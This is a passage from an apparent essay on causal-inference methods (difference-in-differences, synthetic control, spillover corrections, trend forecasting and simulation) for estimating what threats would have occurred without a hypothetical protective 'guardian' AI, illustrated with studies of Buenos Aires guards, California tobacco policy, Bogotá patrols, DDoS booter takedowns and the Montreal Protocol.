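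Donohue and colleagues split the unguarded blocks into 557 "near" blocks, within three blocks of an institution, and 279 "far" ones. They compared only blocks that matched exactly on neighbourhood, thefts in each month before the attack, and whether they had a bank, petrol station or public building. This left 21 guarded blocks, 218 near and 68 far. Guarded blocks had 0.014 fewer thefts per block each month than far blocks, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Near blocks had 0.061 more than far blocks, or about 13 extra thefts a month across the 218 near blocks.

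Thieves moving next door cannot explain all of this apparent displacement. Before the attack, the guarded blocks in the reanalysis had roughly 0.1 thefts a month each, or three or four a month in total, so 13 could not have moved from them to neighbouring blocks. Even the low end of the 95% range for the near blocks, about five, is still more than that total. Donohue and colleagues use "displacement" loosely, for any rise caused by being close to a guarded block, so it may include the effects of thinner patrols or of cars driven out by the parking ban.

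The new comparison group is also fragile. Six blocks in Once make up almost half of the weight in the far group. Of the 21 matched guarded blocks, 15 had no thefts in the months before the attack. Guards had little to deter on those blocks, so a result near zero there is weak evidence that guards don't work.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the original, that car thefts on guarded blocks fell relative to the average unguarded block. But this result depends on the Belgrano neighbourhood, which has only about a fifth of the guarded blocks. The estimated fall there was 0.18 thefts a month, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the other two neighbourhoods. It is unknown whether the guards reduced the total number of thefts, and Donohue and colleagues say the data allow no firm conclusion.

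A guardian's evaluators face another limit in what they could borrow from the Buenos Aires study. The study can estimate the guards' effect on car theft because the government placed them for reasons unrelated to car theft. It doesn't estimate how many bombings the guards prevented, which would have required guards whose placement was unrelated to the risk of bombing.

### Synthetic control

In difference-in-differences, the analyst usually weights every uncovered region equally or picks the ones that seem similar. In synthetic control, the analyst instead calculates weights for the uncovered regions, called donors, so that their weighted average resembles the covered region before deployment. This average serves as a stand-in for the covered region.

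Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set this out formally in 2010. Let X₁ be a list of the covered region's characteristics before deployment, including past threat rates, and let X₀ be a table of the same characteristics for the donors. The weights W are the ones that minimise

‖X₁ − X₀W‖, with every weight at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1.

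The double bars measure the distance between the region and its stand-in, with more important characteristics counting for more. The baseline in any later year is the weighted average of the donors' threat rates in that year.

Suppose a covered region has 110 threats in the year before deployment, and two uncovered donor regions have 80 and 120. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the donors give 20 + 90 = 110, which matches the covered region. Later the donors reach 100 and 140, so the same weights give a baseline of 25 + 105 = 130. If the covered region has 95 threats at that point, the estimated effect is −35.

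Difference-in-differences would give the same answer here, because both donors rose by 20 and so the weights don't matter. If the first donor had instead risen by 10, to 90, and the second by 30, to 150, synthetic control would give a baseline of 135. Difference-in-differences would give 130, because the plain average of the two changes is still 20. The synthetic control figure is better if the covered region is more like the second donor.

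A match in one year is poor evidence of that, since two donors at 80 and 120 can match any region in between. A match over many years is more convincing. Abadie and colleagues explain why with a model in which a region has hidden traits whose importance changes from year to year:

Y_it(0) = δ_t + θ_t Z_i + λ_t μ_i + ε_it.

Here δ_t is whatever affects all regions alike in year *t*, Z_i is the region's measured characteristics, μ_i is its hidden traits and ε_it is passing shocks. The coefficients θ_t and λ_t measure how much the characteristics and the traits matter in that year. For example, μ_i might be the number of people in a region with the skill to misuse a DNA synthesiser. When synthesisers get cheap, λ_t rises and regions with many such people become more dangerous than the rest. Difference-in-differences assumes that λ_t never changes. Synthetic control allows it to change, because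 a stand-in that has tracked a region through both good and bad years probably has about the same μ. If the record is short and the random shocks are large, the stand-in may have matched the shocks instead.

Sometimes no good match exists. Because the weights can't be negative or exceed 1, no weighted average of donors at 80 and 120 can match a region at 150, and Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor. This could be a serious problem for a guardian, since the operators might well begin with the most threatened region in the world, which has no donor above it. Even when the average looks right, the Tax Policy Center's *What Is the Synthetic Control Method?* cautions that averaging two very different places can introduce a subtle bias. For example, averaging a country with no biology laboratories and a country with thousands does not reproduce the conditions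 of a country with a moderate number.

Analysts use placebo tests to judge whether an effect might be due to chance. They pretend that each donor in turn had received the policy, build a stand-in for it from the remaining donors, and see how large an "effect" appears. A donor that never resembled its stand-in will show a large gap for that reason alone, so analysts usually compare the gap after the policy's supposed start with the gap before. If the region that received the policy stands out from all the placebos, chance is a less likely explanation.

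The number of donors limits how strong this evidence can be. With nine donors, the covered region can at best rank first of ten, and a region picked at random would rank first one time in ten. Reaching the conventional 5% threshold takes at least 19 donors, but fewer uncovered regions are left to serve as donors as the guardian spreads.

### California's tobacco programme

Abadie and colleagues applied the method to Proposition 99, which California voters passed in 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for health education and anti-smoking advertising. The data run from 1970 to 2000, and the first 19 years are from before the programme took effect.

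The researchers excluded four states that had begun large tobacco-control programmes of their own, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states as donors. They ended the study period in 2000 because anti-smoking measures were by then spreading to so many states that few usable donors would have remained.

Somebody evaluating a guardian would similarly have to decide whether to include regions that respond by building their own guardians. Excluding them gives a baseline for a world with no guardians, while including them moves the estimate towards a world where only this guardian is missing.

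A simple comparison with the other states would have been unfair because Californians bought 90 packs a head in 1988, while the average in the 38 donor states was 114, and California's sales had been falling faster for about a decade. The stand-in came to 92 packs in 1988 and was within half a pack of California in 1975 and 1980. It was made up of five of the 38 donor states. In *Synthetic Control in Stata*, a teaching page that replicates the study, Utah makes up 33.4% of the stand-in, Nevada 23.5%, Montana 20.2%, Colorado 16.1% and Connecticut 6.8%.

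Abadie and colleagues estimate that by 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than they would have been without the programme. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, a companion page, reports placebo tests in which California ranks first of 39 states. A state picked at random would have a 1/39 chance, or about 2.6%, of ranking first.

The 26-pack estimate is a net effect, so it includes whatever tobacco lobby groups achieved by spending ten times as much in California in 1991–1992 as in 1985–1986. An estimate of a guardian's effect would likewise include any threats the guardian provoked.

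A newer method, synthetic difference-in-differences, combines the two. The analyst weights the donors so that their combined trend runs parallel to the covered region's, even if the levels differ, and gives more weight to the earlier years that best resemble the later period. The analyst then takes the difference in differences. This method can handle a region at 150 even when every donor is lower, provided some mix of donors moves as the region does.

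A third page from the same site, *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata*, compares all three methods on the California data. The average effect over the years after 1988 is −27.35 packs with ordinary difference-in-differences, −19.48 with synthetic control and −15.60 with the combined method. The difference-in-differences estimate is probably too large, because California was already on a steeper downward path. The combined method's 95% interval, based on placebo runs, runs from −35.0 to 3.8, which includes zero.

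The evidence that the programme reduced smoking is still decent, since California stands out among 39 states and all three estimates have the same sign. The size of the reduction is much less certain. The largest estimate is about 75% above the smallest, although both use the same sales figures to evaluate the same policy. A disagreement that large might change reviewers' decision about how much surveillance a guardian's benefits could justify.

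### What a guardian's rollout would need

Both methods work only if the order in which regions are covered doesn't follow expected danger. Difference-in-differences can account for regions that have always been more dangerous, and synthetic control can also account for regions whose danger varies over time in a way that some mix of donor regions shares. Neither can account for operators sending the guardian wherever they have intelligence that an attack is coming, which is what sensible operators would want to do.

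Some rollouts would be more useful than others. If the guardian needs special hardware in each country, delivery dates might depend on factories and ports rather than on the level of threat. Treaty ratification dates would be less useful, because a government may ratify quickly after a scare.

Announcements are harder to avoid, because a guardian can deter only attackers who have heard of it. The Tax Policy Center points out that people stock up on cigarettes before a tax rise, and attackers can similarly act before coverage begins. In the example with 100 and 80 threats, if ten attackers in the regions awaiting coverage read about the launch and strike a year early, the covered regions go from 110 to 60 instead of from 100 to 70. The estimated effect is then −50 − 10 = −60, although the guardian has prevented only 40 attacks and hastened ten others.

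Abadie and colleagues suggest measuring the effect from the first moment when people might react. If the two groups had their usual 100 and 80 threats in the last year before the announcement, then measured from that year, the guardian adds ten threats in the announcement year and removes 50 in the year after, a net reduction of 40. This works only if the analyst knows when people first heard the news, which may be long before any official statement.

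The long record may be the hardest requirement to meet. California had 19 years of sales figures that tax authorities had collected in the same way. A guardian's region would need a comparable record of threats, compiled by police and security agencies before the guardian existed, and the guardian's arrival would probably change which threats are detected. Such a record could exist for attempted intrusions into computer networks.

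For engineered pandemics, the record might contain no known attempts. If a region had none in 19 years, any weighted mixture of other regions with none would match it perfectly, whatever their hidden traits. The estimated baseline would then be zero until someone in a donor region made an attempt.

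## When no region is untouched by the guardian

By protecting one region, the guardian can deter or provoke attacks in regions it doesn't cover, or displace attacks into them. These effects are called spillovers.

An analyst can look for the differences left by spillovers that are stronger in some regions than in others. But difference-in-differences and synthetic control completely miss the common effect, the part of the guardian's influence that reaches all regions equally, because it creates no differences between them.

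### The missing intercept

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to learn about national policies from regional data. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, explains it with government spending. Let x_it be spending in region *i* in year *t*, X_t the average spending across all regions, and y_it the region's output:

y_it = α + β x_it + γ X_t + ε_it.

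Here β is the effect of a region's own spending on its output, and γ is the effect of average spending across all regions on each region's output. γ can be positive, because people in a booming region buy goods from other regions, or negative, because the boom draws workers away from them. If every region spends one unit more, output in each changes by β + γ.

A regional comparison uses differences between regions in the same year, and X_t is the same for all of them. The standard regression gives each year its own constant, or intercept, which absorbs γX_t, so the regression estimates only β. Economists call γX_t the "missing intercept".

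The local effect can have the wrong sign. In an extreme case from the slides, spending has no effect on output in the regions that get the most and lowers it in those that get little. The high-spending regions do better than the others, so comparing regions makes spending appear to raise output, although it lowers output overall.

*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) derives the gap between the local and aggregate multipliers from a small model of regions that share a currency. The regions don't trade with each other and are linked only by a common interest rate. An extra dollar of government spending in a region directly adds a dollar to its output. But it also raises inflation, so the central bank raises the interest rate and households in every region consume less. The local multiplier is 1, while the aggregate multiplier is 1 − θ, where θ is between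 0 and 1 and measures how much the higher interest rate reduces output.

If θ were 0.4, an extra dollar of spending in every region would add only 60 cents to output in each. An economist would still estimate a multiplier of 1 by comparing Virginia with Wisconsin, which gets a smaller share of any rise in national spending. The higher interest rate reduces output equally in both states, so it cancels out of the comparison.

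The guardian's coverage corresponds to spending, and threats correspond to output. Fear of the guardian, or anger at it, could correspond to the interest rate.

### Ten regions and three explanations

Suppose ten regions each have 100 threats a month, and the guardian then starts work in all of them. Threats fall to 86 a month in the five regions with coverage of 0.8, and to 98 in the five with coverage of 0.4.

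The two groups differ by 12 threats and by 0.4 in coverage, so the local effect is −12 / 0.4 = −30 threats per unit of coverage. That amounts to 24 fewer threats in the well-covered regions and 12 fewer in the others. If nothing else had changed, the groups would have 76 and 88 threats. They have 86 and 98, so something has added 10 threats in every region.

Two things can contribute to this shared shift. One is the outside trend, the change that would have happened without the guardian, and the other is the common effect:

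outside trend + common effect = +10.

The baseline is 100 plus the outside trend alone. The data show only the sum of that trend and the guardian's effect, so many explanations fit them equally well.

| Explanation | Outside trend | Common effect | Baseline | Observed mean | Guardian's average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common effect | +10 | 0 | 110 | 92 | −18 |
| Deterrence everywhere | +30 | −20 | 130 | 92 | −38 |
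| Provocation everywhere | −15 | +25 | 85 | 92 | +7 |

Across all ten regions, the guardian prevents 180 threats a month if there is no common effect, and 380 if it deters attackers everywhere. If it provokes them everywhere, it adds 70 threats a month.

The provocation case is the most worrying, because nothing in the record would look wrong. Without the guardian, threats would have fallen to 85 a month in every region. The guardian adds one a month in each well-covered region, where it prevents 24 and provokes 25, and 13 a month in each of the others. But threats have still fallen in all ten regions since the launch, and furthest where coverage is highest, so a government with coverage of 0.4 would ask for more coverage.

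More data of the same kind would not help. With ten thousand regions, we could know the −30 and the +10 very precisely and still be unable to divide the 10 between its two causes. Statisticians call such a baseline "not identified", meaning that even unlimited observations, combined with the stated assumptions, would not fix its value. Checking that the two groups moved in parallel before the launch would not help either, since they could have done so under all three explanations.

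The local effect is still useful for deciding where to put a limited amount of coverage. Moving 0.1 of coverage from one region to another adds three threats a month in the region that loses it and removes three in the region that gains it, whichever explanation is true. But the local effect isn't enough to decide whether to expand the guardian, because that also depends on the common effect. Suppose the common effect grows in proportion to average coverage, which is now 0.6. Full coverage everywhere would then change the average from 92 threats to 80 with no common effect, to about 67 with deterrence, and to about 97 with provocation.

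### Regions with very little coverage

An obvious remedy is to look for regions that the guardian barely covers. De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2025), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, study policies that reach every unit, but in different doses. They use the units with doses close to zero as the control group. Their estimate of the average effect per unit of dose, which gives more weight to units with larger doses, is

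(average change in all units − change in units with almost no dose) / average dose.

Suppose the example also includes a few regions with coverage near zero, where threats rise from 100 to 110. The ten original regions had an average change of −8 and average coverage of 0.6, so the estimate is (−8 − 10) / 0.6 = −30, as before.

These extra regions would help because the shared shift of +10 so far depends on drawing a straight line through two points. A guardian might need most of a region's data before it can do much. Coverage of 0.4 might then remove 2 threats and coverage of 0.8 remove 14, which would give the same counts of 98 and 86 with no shared shift. Barely covered regions would distinguish the two cases, since their counts would stay at 100 if low coverage is nearly useless and rise to 110 if the line is straight.

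With three or more levels of coverage, an analyst can test whether the relation between coverage and the change in outcome is a straight line. The test by de Chaisemartin and colleagues fits a line to the changes, sorts the regions by coverage and keeps a running total of how far each region lies above or below the line. The total stays close to zero if the true relation is straight and drifts away if it curves. If the data pass the test, parallel trends holds, and some regions have almost no coverage, then the average effect per unit of coverage is the same at every level and the ordinary regression gives the right answer.

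Passing the test is weaker evidence when no region has coverage near zero. De Chaisemartin and colleagues show that the line can be straight even if the effect per unit of dose varies, as long as that effect equals a constant plus another constant divided by the dose. A common effect, which they don't discuss, produces this pattern. For example, if the guardian deters 20 threats in every region, whatever its coverage, and removes another 30 per unit of coverage, it removes 44 threats at coverage 0.8, or 55 per unit, and 32 threats at coverage 0.4, or 80 per unit. Both per-unit figures equal 30 + 20 / coverage.

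When no region has coverage near zero, researchers can still bound the baseline if they assume limits on the size of the guardian's effect. Suppose a unit of coverage removes between 0 and 60 threats. In the regions with coverage 0.4, the guardian then removed between 0 and 24 threats. Their count fell by 2, so without the guardian it would have changed by between −2 and +22. The same reasoning for the regions with coverage 0.8 gives a range of −14 to +34. Both ranges must hold, so the change lies between −2 and +22, which puts the baseline between 98 and 122.

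That range excludes the baselines of 130 and 85 only because the assumption rules out the common effects behind them. At coverage 0.4, those baselines require a unit of coverage to remove 80 threats and to add 32.5, respectively. If we allow any effect between these two, the range becomes 85 to 130.

De Chaisemartin and colleagues reanalyse two published studies, with very different results. One concerns China's entry to the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before then, the US Congress had to renew low tariffs on Chinese goods every year, and tariffs would have jumped if it had refused. The dose is the size of the potential jump that each industry no longer faced after 2001, which ranged from 2 to 64 percentage points across 103 industries. A test did not reject the hypothesis that some industries had a dose effectively near zero.

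Employment in the industries with larger doses had already been falling faster before 2001. Allowing each industry its own straight-line trend removed the problem in the checks on earlier years, and the data then passed the test for a straight-line relationship between dose and outcome. The estimated effect on log employment in 2004, per 100 percentage points of tariff risk removed, shrank from −0.54 to −0.31. The sample is small, so the test might have missed a curve, but a more flexible method gave broadly similar results.

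The other study concerns NTV, an independent television channel introduced in Russia in 1996. The original researchers compared the 1995 and 1999 elections across 1,938 subregions and estimated that going from no access to full access raised the vote share of one opposition party, SPS, by 6.65 percentage points. But even the subregion with the least access had 28%, so no subregion was close to untreated. The data failed the straight-line test for four of the five outcomes. When de Chaisemartin and colleagues allowed the effect of full access on the SPS vote to be anything from −13 to +13 points, they could only place the average effect between about −2.9 and +10. Their more flexible method suggested that full access cut turnout by 28 points, which they consider implausible.

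A guardian that gave every country at least moderate coverage would resemble the Russian case. Even if it barely covered some countries, the estimate could be imprecise. In simulations with 100 units and a true effect of 1.67, the estimator that uses units near zero had a standard error of 1.23. With 500 units the standard error fell to 0.54, but the world has only about 200 countries.

None of this reveals a common effect. In the ten-region world, a region with coverage of 0.01 would have 100 + 10 − 0.3 = 109.7 threats under all three explanations. De Chaisemartin and colleagues write each unit's outcome as depending only on its own dose, so a unit with almost no dose has nearly the same outcome as it would in a world without the policy. This is wrong for a guardian if fear or resentment spreads between regions. A region with little or even no coverage shows how many threats arise there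 while a guardian operates elsewhere, whereas the baseline is how many would arise with no guardian anywhere.

### Doubled patrols in Bogotá

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green, Ortega and Tobón, 2021) describes a policing experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, that shows how much spillovers can matter even when officials assign protection at random. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both, or neither. Criminologists generally agreed at the time that such programmes reduce crime on nearby streets as well as on the targeted ones.

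The researchers found modest, imprecisely estimated reductions in crime on the targeted streets, and signs that crime, especially property crime, had moved to nearby streets. Adding the direct and spillover effects together, they could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city.

Small spillovers can add up because a targeted street usually has many neighbours. If a patrol prevents one crime on its own street and each of 20 nearby streets gains 0.05 crimes, the total is unchanged. An evaluator who measured only the targeted street would report a success, and one who used the nearby streets as controls would report an even larger one.

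Blattman and colleagues suggest that police may deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated crimes. If so, a guardian may find it harder to deter people from engineering a pathogen, because that takes months of planning, which gives them time to choose a less protected place.

The experiment detected displacement because displacement was stronger near the targeted streets than far from them. If news of the patrols had made every thief in Bogotá more cautious, crime would have fallen on targeted, nearby and distant streets alike, and comparing them would not have revealed the drop. Randomization ensures the groups were similar at the start, but the guardian can still affect all of them.

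### When every donor region is affected

Synthetic control does no better with a common effect. Sakaguchi and Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, give a formula for the error that spillovers cause. If the guardian changes the threat rate in donor region *i* by s_i, and that donor has weight w_i, then

estimated baseline = true baseline + Σ w_i s_i.

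If s_i equals s for every donor, the error in the baseline is s times the sum of the weights. In the standard method the weights add up to one, so the error is s.

In the earlier example with two donors, weighted 0.25 and 0.75, the estimated baseline was 130 and the estimated effect was −35. If the guardian has deterred 20 attacks in each donor, the true baseline is 150 and the true effect is −55. The error would be 20 with any weights that add up to one. If only the donor with weight 0.25 were affected, the error would be 5, and the analyst could avoid it by replacing that donor with an unaffected one.

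A proportional effect biases the estimate in the same way. If fear of the guardian cuts threats by 10% in every donor, the estimated baseline is 10% too low. Placebo tests wouldn't reveal a common effect of either kind, because each donor and its own stand-in would change together.

Researchers have proposed several ways of dealing with contaminated donors. In *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024) try to identify and remove them. They use data from before the policy to forecast each donor's outcome once the policy starts, then drop donors whose outcomes differ too much from the forecast.

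Screening works well when only some donors are affected. In one set of simulations, 80% of 1,000 possible donors had a spillover of −2, which would cause an average error of 1.6 if the analyst ignored it. When the donors' random variation was low or moderate, screening did almost as well as knowing which donors were unaffected. It did worse when the random variation was about as large as the spillover, though averaging the data over five periods before screening largely fixed that. The researchers also added a fake donor, a noisy copy of California, to the data on California's tobacco programme. It pulled the estimated effect towards zero until screening removed it.

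However, a forecast can fail either because the policy affected the donor or because the hidden conditions that drive all regions changed at the same moment. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee treat every failure as a spillover, and show that their method wrongly discards donors when a hidden condition shifts just as the policy begins.

Checking donor regions, the regions used to estimate the baseline, against their forecasts cannot separate the guardian's spillovers from an outside trend. Suppose every donor was forecast to have 100 threats but had 110. An analyst who attributes the extra 10 to spillovers must discard every donor, while one who attributes them to an outside trend keeps them all and reports a baseline of 110. Donors can also match their forecasts and still give the wrong baseline. If an outside trend adds 20 threats in every region and the guardian deters 20, every donor stays at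 100 and passes the screening, although the baseline without the guardian is 120.

*Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (Fernández-Morales, Oganisian and Lee, 2025) keeps nearby donors but can give them less weight. It studies a tax on sweetened drinks that Philadelphia introduced in 2017. Sales fell in the city and rose just outside it, probably because people drove there to shop. The neighbouring areas would normally be good donors because they resemble Philadelphia, but they are also the most contaminated. The method therefore gives each donor a score that combines similarity to the treated area with distance from it. Baltimore seems a good donor because it is both similar to Philadelphia and far enough away.

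Using distant regions for comparison assumes that spillovers weaken with distance. That is reasonable for shoppers and perhaps for smugglers, but an attacker who breaks into computer networks can choose a target on another continent as easily as one next door. An analyst could measure distance in other ways, such as by how much software two regions share. But if the guardian affects every region equally, no measure of distance will identify an unaffected one.

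Sakaguchi and Tagawa model the spillovers instead of avoiding them. In their model, each donor's outcome depends partly on the outcomes of its neighbours. The analyst specifies beforehand who counts as a neighbour, then uses data from before the policy to estimate a number ρ for how strongly neighbours influence one another. With a single donor that fully matches the covered region, the correction is simple:

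true effect = estimated effect / (1 − ρ).

For example, if the estimated effect is −35 and ρ is 0.3, the true effect is −50.

They applied the full model to California, counting states as neighbours if they share a land border. They found that the tobacco programme had also reduced smoking in other states, most in Nevada and less in Idaho and Utah. Nevada and Utah make up more than half of California's usual stand-in. After correcting for this, they estimated a larger effect in California than the standard method does.

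The model is weak for a guardian because it estimates ρ from the years before launch. ρ measures how threats in one region influenced threats in another, for instance when criminals copied a successful attack abroad. A guardian would create a new kind of influence, because attackers everywhere would hear about it at once. Sakaguchi and Tagawa state that their model rules out spillovers through unobserved factors, and a guardian's worldwide reputation would probably be such a factor. If regions had never influenced one another before launch, ρ would be zero, and the model would make no correction even if attackers everywhere became frightened afterwards.

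### Separating the common effect from the outside trend

Information from outside the regional comparison could reveal the effect common to all regions, but Moll guesses in the slides that there is "no general solution" and that the answer will depend on the application.

Changes in the guardian's total coverage over time are one source of evidence. Matthes and colleagues combine regional comparisons with a model of how regional economies move together over the years. If they know how much more strongly national spending shocks reach Virginia than Wisconsin, they can look for that pattern in the data to reconstruct when the shocks happened, then see how the whole economy changed after each one. This works only if the shocks are unrelated to anything else moving the economy and a few common factors describe how the regions move together.

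The results depend on how rich the data are. With yearly figures for US states, Matthes and colleagues could trace the spending shocks well but learned relatively little about the aggregate multiplier. With quarterly figures for counties, they found large and significant effects of stock market wealth on total employment and wages. A guardian launched only once would provide a single shock, when many other things might also be changing. The method would need the guardian's total coverage to rise and fall repeatedly for reasons unrelated to the level of danger.

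Suppose a hardware fault halves coverage in all ten regions for a few months while the outside trend stays the same. If any common effect also halves, average threats rise from 92 to 101 with no common effect, rise to 111 with deterrence, and fall to 88.5 with provocation. The fault would then give good evidence about which explanation is right. But if attackers don't notice the fault, they will be just as frightened or angry as before, and the average rises to 101 under all three explanations. We can therefore learn about the common effect from an interruption only if attackers know about the interruption, and some of them may then change their timing to exploit it.

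Another approach is to use estimates from a different event. Wolf, in *The Missing Intercept* (2023), gives conditions under which the wider economy responds to a change in private spending exactly as it does to a change in government spending. Under these conditions, economists can use existing estimates of the total effect of government spending, made from national data, to fill in the missing intercept for private spending. Wolf applies this to the 2008 US tax rebates and argues that if the government spending multiplier is about one, as estimates suggest, the missing intercept is close to zero.

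A guardian's evaluators would need an earlier event that frightened or provoked attackers everywhere, as a guardian does, and whose total effect they already knew. The closest example might be a large international police operation against a criminal marketplace, but it would be a poor match because, unlike a guardian, it eventually ends.

Evidence about attackers' motives could also narrow the possibilities. If the guardian provokes 25 threats a month in every region, those threats make up more than a quarter of the 92 observed. Investigators who read captured messages and interviewed suspects should then find that many attackers were reacting to the guardian. If they found almost none, it would be hard to defend the provocation explanation. Deterrence is harder to check this way, because people who never start an attack leave little to investigate.

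If the outside trend were known, the analyst could calculate both the common effect and the baseline. For example, if threats would have risen by 30 without the guardian, the common effect is −20 and the baseline is 130. The analyst can't observe that trend in any region while the guardian is running, so they have to forecast it from earlier data, simulate it, or choose a range of plausible values.

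## Forecasting or simulating the world without the guardian

The simplest way to estimate how many threats would arise without the guardian is to extend the trend in threat counts from before its deployment. An analyst can also simulate how attackers and defenders would behave without the guardian present.

### Extending the old trend

The closest worked examples come from police action against booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers use them to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams. Closing a booter can affect attacks almost anywhere, so researchers have no obvious group of unaffected targets for comparison.

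Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared attack counts with a forecast instead. Their main data came from honeypots, decoy machines that imitate the servers booters exploit and so record who is under attack. They also collected the running totals that booters advertise on their own sites. They fitted this model to weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks in week *t*) = a + b·t + S_t + d·I_t.

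Here a sets the starting level, b is the weekly growth, and S_t corrects for the time of year. I_t is 1 in the weeks that a police action affected and 0 in the others. The baseline is the same formula with d set to zero.

In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domains. For the next ten weeks d was −0.393, so attacks were about 32% below the baseline (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). Two years earlier a large hacking forum had closed its booter section, and attacks fell 30% below the baseline for 13 weeks.

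One operation may also have provoked attacks. After Dutch police led the closure of a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% worldwide for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%. Collier and colleagues presume these were reprisals.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of model to study a larger operation. In December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. The study used four sets of attack counts from July 2021 to June 2023. The table shows the rough fall in the raw counts after the first seizures, then the model's estimate of the reduction due to the police. The last column shows the model's estimate for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

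| Source of the counts | Weekly attacks, before and after | Estimated reduction | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 37% reduction |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | no significant change |
| Netscout, a security company (attack types typical of booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 18% reduction |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | no significant change |

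Two of the four sources show a drop at Christmas 2021 about as large as the one that followed the seizures. With only two Christmases in the record, nobody can say how much of the later drop was due to the police rather than the holiday. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the takedown's effect.

Any effect lasted six weeks at most. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the May seizures, all 11 affected booters came back, in a median of 42 hours, and attacks did not fall significantly. The revived sites from the first wave drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, but the number of attacks recovered, presumably because customers had found newer booters or other methods.

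### How a forecast goes stale

The effects of the police actions wore off, so the researchers could fit the trend to the weeks after each effect as well as the weeks before it. If a guardian never stops working, its evaluators can estimate the trend without it only from the years before deployment, and they have to extrapolate further every year.

A small uncertainty in the growth rate becomes a large uncertainty in the forecast as growth compounds. Collier and colleagues estimated that attacks grew by about 1% a week, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 1.1%. Over one year, that range gives a rise of between 60% and 77%, but over ten years, attacks multiply by between 108 and 305. Neither ten-year figure is believable, and both assume that growth continues at a constant rate.

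In the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, attack counts were flat until the beginning of 2017, then nearly tripled over the next two years on the fitted trend. An analyst forecasting at the end of 2016 would have had good reason to predict that they would stay flat. Most of the growth came from a single technique, which exploits a protocol called LDAP. Nothing in the earlier counts indicated how popular that technique would become.

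A forecast can also miss a change in attackers' methods. After the 2018 seizures the honeypot counts levelled off, but from March 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues believe booters were switching to attacks that send traffic directly from hijacked computers, which the honeypots do not record. A guardian's baseline could be wrong in the same way if it extended the trend in known kinds of attack while attackers moved to new ones.

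Data from another country can sometimes show that a baseline extended from past trends is wrong. From late 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search adverts warning people in Britain that DDoS attacks are illegal. On an index where June 2016 equals 100, the slope of British attacks fell from 3.2 before the campaign to about zero during it. Extending the earlier trend assumes that the slope would have stayed at 3.2 without the adverts. But in the United States, where nobody saw them, the slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8 over the same period. British growth may well have sped up too, in which case the adverts prevented more attacks than the British trend suggests. This kind of comparison isn't possible if a guardian AI protects every country.

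### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

A simulation can be more accurate than a trend if its builders understand what drives the outcome. The best-known example concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates the "world avoided", in which nobody regulates CFCs.

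The model divides the atmosphere into cells of 2° by 2.5° in 55 layers, up to 80 km, and tracks 35 gases as they move and react. It includes feedback from ozone loss. With less ozone, the air absorbs less sunlight and cools, which changes the winds and the speed of the reactions that destroy ozone.

The simulation covered 1974 to 2065, with production of CFCs and similar gases growing by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of the ozone it had in 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Midsummer sun in the northern mid-latitudes would then burn fair skin in about five minutes instead of fifteen.

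The chemistry in this result is well tested. When Newman and colleagues ran the simulation with actual emissions, the simulated ozone agreed well with observations, though it was slightly too high. Simulated chlorine in the upper stratosphere peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then fell by 0.8% a year. Satellites measured about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006, and the measured chlorine was falling at the same rate.

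The 3% growth rate is an assumption about what people would have done, so atmospheric measurements can't test it. It looks cautious, because CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year up to 1974. An earlier team assumed about 7%, and its simulated stratospheric chlorine reached 9 parts per billion in 2002 rather than 2019. From 1974 to 2020, production would grow about 4-fold at 3% a year and about 22-fold at 7%.

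Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how high emissions would have gone. They offer their simulation partly as a range of CFC levels from which readers can choose. Because total ozone falls roughly linearly as chlorine rises, readers who assume different emissions can estimate how much ozone would remain.

The simulation assumes that nobody ever limits CFCs, which is least plausible in the later decades. Shortly before 2040, the global average ozone layer becomes thinner than the threshold scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole, yet CFC production keeps growing by 3% a year. People would surely have reacted long before then. Even without the Montreal Protocol, another treaty or national bans would probably have limited CFCs a few years later.

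In *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012) repeated the exercise with a separately built model. The ozone layer collapsed at about the same time and by about the same amount. They also switched off the reactions on particle surfaces that Newman and colleagues had blamed for the sudden loss of ozone over the tropics, and the collapse still happened, but later.

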